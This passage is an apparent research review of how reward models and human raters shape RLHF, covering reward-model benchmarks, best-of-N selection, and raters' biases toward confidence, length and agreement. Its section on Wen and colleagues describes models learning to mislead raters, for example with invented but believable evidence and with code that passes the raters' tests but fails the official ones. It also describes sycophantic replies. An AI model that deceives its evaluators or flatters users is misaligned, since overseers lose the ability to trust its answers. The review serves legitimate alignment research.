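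Yoon and colleagues' remedy is to add a bonus based on the probability that the frozen reference model assigns to the response, given only the request. A response that ignores the request should have a low probability and so receive a smaller bonus. Models trained with this bonus beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three tests that grade responses against written criteria.

### Preference rewards and rubrics for models that reason

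Bhaskar and colleagues found that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained mainly on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than models they trained with a preference reward. In their method, the model also reasons at length before it answers, but a reward model trained on human preferences scores the answer. They trained a matching version of each model with ordinary RLHF and no thinking. They used GRPO for both, on about 7,500 prompts from real conversations.

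The table gives scores before and after this stage. "Chat" is the average of WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which all use a model as the judge.

| Starting model | Chat, RLHF | MMLU-Redux, RLHF | Chat, with thinking | MMLU-Redux, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 → 32.1 | 59.7 → 61.2 | 11.5 → 35.4 | 61.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 → 31.0 | 65.2 → 72.8 | 18.8 → 34.7 | 62.1 → 67.3 |
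| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 → 35.8 | 64.8 → 71.7 | 19.4 → 44.0 | 70.6 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 → 31.8 | 67.2 → 73.1 | 21.1 → 39.2 | 60.5 → 71.5 |

Thinking raised the final chat score, which reflects judges' preferences, by 3 to 8 points in all four pairs. In three of those pairs, however, the model with thinking scored up to 5.5 points lower on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge exam, than the model without it.

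RLHF with a preference reward on everyday conversations raised MMLU-Redux by 1.5 to 7.6 points, even though the reward used no answer key. Part of this gain made up for losses from the earlier SFT stage, which had cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 70.0 to 64.8 and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 75.4 to 67.2. The Qwen model never returned to its original score. When Bhaskar and colleagues skipped SFT and applied RLHF to the Llama base model, MMLU-Redux rose from 36.6 to 55.2. A few thousand chat prompts can't have taught the model that much knowledge, so most of the gain must come from drawing out what it already knew.

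Written rubrics are another way to reward qualities that an answer key misses. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, and a language model judged how well each response met it. Training Command R7B on these scores substantially improved its instruction following on IFEval. It also raised the model's scores on MATH-500 by 2.0 to 2.6 points and on AIME 2024 by 3.7 to 4.3, although the training contained no mathematics. These gains are 10 to 13 problems on MATH-500 and about one on AIME, so they are better evidence that the checklists didn't harm the model's mathematical ability than that they improved it.

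## Tests of reward models against both goals

A developer can test a reward model without using it to train a language model. One test gives the reward model a right and a wrong answer to the same question and counts how often the right one gets the higher score. Another uses pairs of answers on which people have voted. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used real voters to check whether a reward model that did well on the first test also produced a language model that people liked.

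### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

For the correctness test, Frick and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, IFEval and the programming test MBPP-Plus. Language models answered each question 32 times, and each pair of right and wrong answers came from the same model. For the preference test, they used 16,038 Arena votes on answers from 20 leading models.

They then used nine public reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from Arena visitors, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH's training set. Each reward model scored all the answers. Its top-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank, the same for all nine reward models. They trained each copy with DPO on one reward model's pairs, so the copies differed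 only in the reward model used. For six days in September 2024, Arena visitors compared the copies blind with one another and with three unmodified Llama models.

| Reward model | Right answer scored higher, five tests (%) | MATH only (%) | Arena rating after training | Rating with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 79 | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 71 | 1209 | 1203 |
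| InternLM2-7B | 60 | 73 | 1204 | 1201 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64 | 68 | 1200 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61 | 71 | 1189 | 1185 |
| None (original Llama) | – | – | 1178 | 1177 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61 | 70 | 1176 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56 | 63 | 1173 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63 | 70 | 1173 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61 | 65 | 1172 | 1170 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about ten points. Four of the reward models clearly improved the Llama model, one more may have, and the other four made no detectable difference. The biggest gain was 38 points, which means the improved model would win about 55 of every 100 votes against the original. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last.

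Accuracy on human votes predicted these ratings better than accuracy on correctness did. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their tests and the ratings. The correlation for accuracy on human votes reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by the kinds of prompt it handled worst. Accuracy on correctness also predicted the ratings to some extent. Based on the figures in the table, its correlation with them was about 0.60 for the five tests together and 0.75 for MATH, the best single test.

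The average over five tests can mislead. Of the two InternLM2 reward models, the 20-billion-parameter one picked right answers more often, but the Llama trained on its choices rated 31 points lower than the Llama trained on the smaller model's choices. The larger reward model's whole lead in correctness came from programming, where it scored 58% and the smaller one scored 44%. The smaller one scored higher on MATH.

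A reward model's scores also imply a ranking of the 20 chatbots, but how well that ranking matched the voters' ranking had almost no correlation with the final ratings. DPO labels depend on a finer task, choosing between two answers to one prompt. Among these nine reward models, a higher score on RewardBench, an earlier public test of reward models, tended to go with a lower Arena rating.

Frick and colleagues also computed the ratings with a statistical correction for length and formatting, which reduced the best model's lead over the original from 38 points to 32 and left the top five in the same order. So length and formatting explain only a small part of the gain, though the correction doesn't cover tone or confidence. Preference accuracy predicted the corrected ratings slightly less well than the uncorrected ones, while correctness predicted both equally well. Some reward models may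 have learned the voters' taste in formatting as well as their judgement of content, which could explain this difference.

With only nine reward models, the correlations are very uncertain. The usual 95% interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the correlation for the five correctness tests drops from 0.60 to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. The finding that preference accuracy predicts better is therefore only tentative. The preference test also had an advantage, because its data came from the same website as most of the training prompts and all of the final votes. Several of the researchers had worked on Athene, which came top, but the voting was blind. The experiment covered one starting model and one algorithm, and it measured only what people preferred, not whether the trained models got more questions right.

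### Different reward models for mathematics and chat

Ivison and colleagues measured both accuracy and a judge's preferences after training. They built four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion, and used each one to train Tülu 2 13B with PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained one reward model of each size on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mixture of six datasets. The best-of-16 column gives average test scores when the reward model was used only to choose among 16 answers from the SFT model.

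| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | All tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback produced the best GSM8K score, raising the policy from 46.0 to 58.0. The 70B reward model trained on the mixture produced a better AlpacaEval 2 score, surprisingly, since the mixture was the one with added mathematical data.

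The GSM8K gap of 6.5 points could be chance, since Ivison and colleagues seem to have tested on 200 problems, which would make the gap 13 problems. But when they repeated PPO with more math and coding prompts, the same reward model led again, by 56.5 to 52.0. The AlpacaEval gap of 4.9 points is about four times the variation that Ettinger and colleagues saw when they retested finished models.

Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters with UltraFeedback data raised the best-of-16 average by 4.2 points but the average after PPO by only 0.6. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the lowest figure in each of the last three columns, though by small margins.

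### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks one of $N$ answers, leaves the language model itself unchanged. With two answers, the benefit follows directly from the reward model's accuracy on pairs. If the language model is right with probability $p$, and the reward model picks the right answer from a mixed pair with probability $a$, the selected answer is right with probability

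$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a$$

When $p$ is 30%, a reward model that guesses ($a = 0.5$) leaves accuracy at 30%. One with $a = 0.7$ raises it to 38%, and a perfect one raises it to 51%. With 16 answers, a perfect reward model would reach 99.7%. Real reward models do much worse, partly because a larger $N$ also adds more wrong answers that the model might score highest.

*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) used 14 reward models, one of which only measures length, to reanalyse Frick and colleagues' data, which has 32 answers to each question across five tests. In 30 of the 70 combinations of model and test, taking the highest-scoring answer did worse than always taking the answer in one fixed position, such as the seventeenth. That position was chosen in hindsight as the best of the 32, so its advantage is luck. With about 500 questions, the luckiest position should score roughly four points above a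 random pick. In those 30 cases, the reward model therefore added at most about four points over a random pick, and possibly nothing.

The results also depend on which model wrote the answers. InternLM2-7B picked a correct answer from 32 candidates 58% of the time when Llama-3-8B wrote them, ranking third among the 14 reward models. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, it picked a correct one 46% of the time and ranked tenth.

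A benchmark can still predict which reward models will be good at picking answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench in which a reward model usually has to find the one good answer among four. They ran 113 reward models on it and also had each one choose among 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, on GSM8K, MATH, AlpacaEval 2 and four other tests. The correlation between the benchmark scores and the results of this selection was 0.87. They used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that selection made less difference.

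### The same reward models used for PPO

Malik and colleagues then trained Tülu 3 8B SFT itself with PPO, using 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows six of the runs. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
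|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the top row had the best benchmark score of the 17 and selected the best answers, but PPO with it barely improved the policy. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark. Excluding three reward models that Malik and colleagues made bad on purpose, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.72.

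That negative figure comes from a mismatch between the policy and some of the reward models, in either starting model or training data. Nine of the reward models started from the Tülu 3 family, like the policy, and were trained on data that included the Tülu prompts used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but all nine PPO results fell between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward models that gave worse PPO results had either started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or been trained only on Skywork data. Running PPO again with a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap for the Llama-based ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to a model from their own policy's family, instead of using the top-scoring reward model as it is.

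The failure in the top row is puzzling because the best-of-16 test used answers from the same Tülu model that PPO later trained. The reward model could evidently pick out that model's better answers, at least on test questions and before training changed the answers.

### Why a reward model can select well and train badly

Selection depends only on which answer scores highest, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the following example, a model answers a question correctly half the time, and two reward models both rank its answers perfectly. The last row applies the formula for $\pi^*$ with $\beta = 1$.

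| | Share of answers | Score, narrow gap | Score, wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but plausible | 49% | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Gibberish | 1% | −1 | −1 |
| **Accuracy with best-of-4** | | 94% | 94% |
| **Accuracy after training** | | 53% | 87% |

The reward model with the narrow gap spends most of its range on gibberish that the policy hardly ever writes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N selection, but policy-gradient training, which includes PPO and GRPO, can be arbitrarily slow if the policy's likely answers all get similar scores. The spread of those scores, called the reward variance, depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works for one policy may barely improve another. This could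 explain the poor PPO results with the Llama-based reward models.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for human preferences. One of the reward models they trained it on was an artificial one that ranked every pair of answers as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. It improved the Pythia model more slowly than ordinary reward models that ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the Pythia model's own answers correctly. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in ArmoRM's score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the Pythia model's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because of the artificial reward model, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful in general. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped helping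 sooner, and some led to over-optimisation. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones.

Wide gaps between a reward model's scores don't help if it ranks responses poorly. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest increase in that model's own score, but no matching increase in ArmoRM's score.

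Frick and colleagues' method discarded the distances between scores, since DPO used only the labels "preferred" and "rejected". This may be why a reward model's accuracy predicted their results fairly well. Accuracy is a much worse predictor in policy-gradient training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This study also used ArmoRM in place of human judges, though a GPT judge gave similar results.

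Shang and colleagues explain this by showing that some errors do little damage and some even help. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives has little effect on training. A wrong score for a bad answer also usually does no harm if it is still below the policy's average. An error can help when a mediocre answer is common and the best answer is rare. If their true values are 0.8 and 1, training on those values first concentrates probability on the mediocre answer and can stall there. Scoring the mediocre answer too low avoids this. A version of accuracy that ignores some of the harmless errors predicted improvement better in most cases, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

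Other papers look for better tests. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, had a correlation of only 0.37 with results after RLHF. When a choice counted as correct only if the reasons were also sound, the correlation was 0.95. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the reward models' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with those results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual's preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO. This was higher than for two older tests, but the published values suggest that perhaps six reward models were compared, too few to establish any of these correlations.

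## Studies of what human raters reward

The covariance rule implies that preference training can raise accuracy only where raters tend to favour correct answers. A rater who can't tell that an answer is wrong has to choose on other grounds, such as how confident it sounds.

### Better answers or more convincing ones

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks. In QuALITY, the model picks one of two answers to a question about a roughly 5,000-token passage and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the problem's tests (34 on average).

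Raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each came from the model before or after RLHF, and they were paid more for correct judgments. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on Arena votes and another on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For APPS, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests, to imitate the raters, who had written roughly two simple tests per program in a pilot. In the table, approval means that a rater judged the answer correct, and the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

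| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts (%) | Approval of wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| QuALITY, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

True accuracy barely changed, and Wen and colleagues report that it fell by 1.8 points in the run with Arena votes. In the second QuALITY run, the raters ended up less accurate than chance. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the raters in every run, so a few easily misled people can't explain the result. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since the raters used the full three minutes on QuALITY and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

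Before RLHF, the QuALITY model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. After RLHF, they were consistent, and the invented evidence in them was more believable. In one APPS example, the program generated after RLHF passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The program generated before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

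In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the original study's training. The code cut each QuALITY story to fewer than 500 tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models had little basis for rewarding correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

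They then repeated the run with the general reward model, giving both models the full story, switching to a newer Llama, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

This undermines the claim that a standard RLHF pipeline produces misleading models, at least for QuALITY. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the APPS model, where the code truncated roughly a third of the prompts. Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld information from the reward model because hurried people can't check a long text either. That is a reasonable point, since most people need around 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens and the raters had three. The corrected run shows what training can do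 when the judge has the evidence, but those raters had too little time to read it all.

The human results are also still useful evidence about raters, even if the training was unusual. People who could read the passage and had a financial incentive to be right still approved up to 70% of the wrong answers.

### Confident wording

Raters also miss errors in answers from models not trained to fool them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or uncertain. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully marked 300 of them themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

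| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the group where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 6, 12 and 14 errors in groups of 50 to 60 answers. These counts are too small to establish that authoritative answers contained more errors, but they are enough to show that the crowd workers missed most of the errors in answers written without an instruction or in an authoritative tone. However, the researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so they were not independent judges.

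The crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they were paid £0.60 for each pair of answers and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers, so few could have checked many facts.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. Raters may reward confidence for its own sake, or better answers may simply sound more confident. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways.

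### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in the human choices recorded in HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the others were equal. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

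In a second experiment, crowd workers saw a user's misconception and two replies. One explained why the user was wrong, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. The workers tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The preference model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 also usually scored the correction higher when it included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions the model scored the persuasive wrong reply higher 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the model scored the wrong reply higher 95% of the time.

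This was a hard test for the raters, who had no internet access. For each of the 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues had used a preference model to pick the best of 4,096 sycophantic replies. The experiment shows that raters can prefer a sycophantic reply to a correct one, but not that they usually do. The test was easier than real use in one way, because the raters didn't hold the mistaken beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Ordinary users may therefore be worse than these raters at noticing flattery. The problem became public in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable GPT-4o update.

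Later work suggests that much of the preference for agreement is harmless. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model grade how much answers in three preference datasets agreed with users' claims, and whether those claims were valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

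| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual, contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. On factual claims, raters favoured agreement more when the user was right, so some of what looks like flattery is a preference for correct answers. More worryingly, Arena visitors who had made invalid moral or interpersonal claims favoured agreement by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which sampled raters across five countries to capture diverse values, the corresponding figure was slightly negative. How a dataset is collected evidently affects the result, although the three datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

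Unlike the regression by Sharma and colleagues, these gaps do not adjust for other differences between the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a dataset with many valid claims could favor agreement for good reasons, but a model trained on it could still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

Evidence is mixed on how training with HH-RLHF affects truthfulness. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on the dataset, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%. Most of the drop came during SFT, when the models were imitating the preferred answers, before they learned from any comparisons. Ivison and colleagues skipped that step by starting from a model already fine-tuned on other data, and their DPO run on HH-RLHF raised the truthfulness score by 9 points. The losses Li and colleagues found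 therefore probably come more from the quality of the answers in the dataset than from how raters chose between them.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain from RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (human comparisons of answers to general questions), Stack (upvotes on technical answers), and RLCD (synthetic preferences). They then compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. In a separate run, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length.

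| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, usual reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Language models simulating human raters judged each model's answers against the SFT model's, so the win rates don't measure how much people like length. Longer answers also didn't always win more often. On WebGPT, the length-only model won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PPO with a KL penalty makes answers more descriptive as well as longer.

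The reward models amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the training data. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, and it correctly predicted 61.5% of held-out human choices. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs by length, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. In DPO, the margin between preferred and rejected answers can also grow through length alone.

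Studies of human raters suggest that length and formatting have a modest effect on ratings. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. When Frick and colleagues corrected Arena ratings for length and formatting, their best model kept most of its lead. Testers of Olmo 3 Instruct preferred a version that wrote less.

### More time, expertise or help

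Careful checking helps people find errors. Hosking and colleagues marked almost five times as many factual errors as crowdworkers did in answers written without a special instruction. But they didn't record their preferences, so this doesn't show how often an expert would prefer the correct answer.

Asking raters to look for errors first may also help. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from one group that had just gone through a list of errors and another that had not seen it. The first group's scores followed the marked errors more closely for almost every error type. This method takes little extra effort, but raters can only take account of the errors they notice, and these raters missed most of the factual ones.

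Wen and colleagues trained their raters, offered them a bonus for accuracy, and gave them either the passage or the means to run the code. The raters still approved many wrong answers, so access to evidence isn't enough when people have too little time to use it.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) checked an LLM judge on 1,920 pairs by having expert annotators compare model answers with reference answers on one criterion at a time. The judge matched the experts on 98.4% of safety verdicts, 77.6% of factuality verdicts and 63.2% of conciseness verdicts. Janiak and colleagues suggest that higher win rates in earlier work may partly reflect style or conciseness rather than factual accuracy. They did not ask the experts which answer they preferred overall.

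These studies make it plausible that raters with more time or expertise would choose correct answers more often. None measured how much more often, because none had people choose between the same right and wrong answers with and without the extra time or expertise.

### When raters are right to disagree with an answer key

An answer key does not measure most of what people want from a chatbot. Many requests, such as for a poem or a list of ideas, have no correct answer. Even when one exists, people reasonably care whether the model answered the question they asked, in the form they needed. In Hosking and colleagues' first study, refusals lowered overall scores more than any other fault, which seems fair because refusing a reasonable request is useless to the person who made it. Singhal and colleagues also accept that longer answers may be more informative.

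In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On QuALITY, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "not sure". This was sensible, because someone who can't tell whether an answer is right shouldn't rely on it. Without convincing explanations, the higher accuracy did little to help readers who didn't have the answer key.

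A preference is harder to defend if it depends on not noticing a mistake, so a useful test is whether people would keep their choice once they knew about the error. A pupil who wants to learn how to solve the muffin problem might still choose the friendly explanation after spotting the faulty multiplication, since the method is sound and the slip is easy to fix. The bakery's owner, who needs to know the takings, would probably switch to the curt answer.

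Wen and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues asked their raters directly about correctness, so the approvals in the first study and the missed errors in the second can't be matters of taste. The preference datasets are more ambiguous. They record which answer won, so a vote for a wrong answer could come from a rater who missed the error or from one who saw it and cared more about something else.

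### Which answers a rater can check

The tasks below are ordered roughly from easy to hard to check. None of these studies had raters judge answers to GSM8K or MMLU questions, so the positions of those two tests are inferred from what checking their answers involves.

| What the rater judges | What checking takes | Evidence on raters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refused | A glance | Agreement of 0.94, where 1 is perfect |
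| GSM8K solution | Redoing two to eight steps of arithmetic | – |
| APPS program | Finding a test that exposes the error | 31% wrong verdicts before RLHF, 46% after |
| Facts in a summary or guide | Looking up each claim | Agreement of 0.64, and most errors missed |
| MMLU question that needs specialist recall | Knowing the subject or researching it | Untrained people score 34.5% |
| Answer about a long story, in three minutes | Finding the right part of the story | 41–43% wrong verdicts before RLHF, 48–59% after |

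GSM8K answers are among the easier ones for raters to check because doing so needs no outside knowledge. When two solutions give different final numbers, the rater also knows that at least one is wrong. Raters who redo the calculations could therefore give a strong signal in favour of correct answers.

MMLU questions vary more in how easy they are to check. The elementary mathematics questions are about as easy as GSM8K's, but most raters couldn't check those on professional law and medicine without research. Suppose that people know the answers to some of the questions and guess the rest. The untrained workers' score of 34.5% then means that they knew about 13% of the answers, and the estimated expert score of 89.8% means that experts would know about 86%. Given one right and one wrong answer and no other clues, an untrained rater would pick the right one 56% of the time and an expert 93%.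 If a model is right 60% of the time, letting a rater choose between two of its answers would raise accuracy to 63% with untrained raters and 81% with experts.

The untrained raters' small advantage could easily disappear. When they don't know the answer, they may choose the more confidently worded one instead of guessing at random. If that answer is wrong in more than about 57% of these pairs, they will pick wrong answers more often than right ones overall, and a reward model trained on their choices will lower accuracy.

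## Observations of public models: leaderboards and releases

Many of the chatbots that Arena visitors vote on also have published exam scores, and the models with higher scores generally win more votes. The strength of this correlation varies a lot depending on which models are compared, and even a strong correlation is little evidence of how preference training affects any one model.

### How closely exam scores and preferences agree

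In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied 26 chat models, from half a billion parameters up to Mixtral 8x22B. They combined scores on 12 tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was 70.8%. The capability score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Arena ratings and 0.79 with MT-Bench, where a language model is the judge. The tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so Arena votes agreed with the tests about as well as the tests agreed among themselves.

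Ren and colleagues conclude that measures of human preference mostly reflect general capability. They warn that a developer can present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. But a rank correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 39% of the variation in ranks, so many models could be much more popular than their exam scores suggest. Even if all 26 models had Arena ratings, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.3 to 0.8.

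Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, collected far more human judgements. They paid 2,104 people to compare answers from Llama 2 Chat with answers from GPT-3.5, on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations, with at least three people judging each comparison. Most of the 160 benchmark scores correlated strongly with the human ratings. However, ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to elicit harmful or dishonest answers fell as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for help with language and for open question answering showed no clear relation to most benchmarks.

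The study covers 160 benchmarks and 55 categories of human rating, but only four models. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of agreeing perfectly, so chance alone could produce over 300 perfect matches among the 8,800 pairs of benchmark and rating category. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the correlations reduce to three dimensions, which they interpret as underlying kinds of performance, but correlations across four models can never have more than three. They warn that the small sample limits how far their predictions of human ratings will generalise.

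Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, started with 4,576 open models and kept 4,364 with complete results. They had no human votes on these models, so they used reward models to score each model's answers to the prompts in IFEval. They then compared the resulting ranking with the models' combined score on five other benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and MATH.

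They also tried giving each of the 21,065 benchmark questions its own weight. A ranking loss much like the one used for reward models set the weights from the smaller models' results, and the test was whether the weighted score would rank the larger models correctly. These are the rank correlations for the larger models:

| Preference, and the reward model behind it | 30B and up, plain score | 30B and up, weighted | 70B and up, plain score | 70B and up, weighted |
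|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, GPT2 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, ArmoRM | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, DPA | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The plain scores agree with preferences much less well here than in the study by Ren and colleagues. One likely reason is that the models in each column are closer in size and so differ less in ability. Larger differences in ability would make the two rankings more similar. The correlation also depends on what is used as a stand-in for human opinion. Two reward models, both intended to measure helpfulness, give correlations of 0.33 and 0.05 for the same group.

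The weighted scores show that exam results contain information about which models a reward model will score highly, and that a simple total loses much of that information. This doesn't mean a developer should train on the questions with the largest weights. The published formula allows negative weights, so the method may give credit for wrong answers to some questions if the models that get them wrong tend to have a pleasing style.

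### A correlation across models and a change within one

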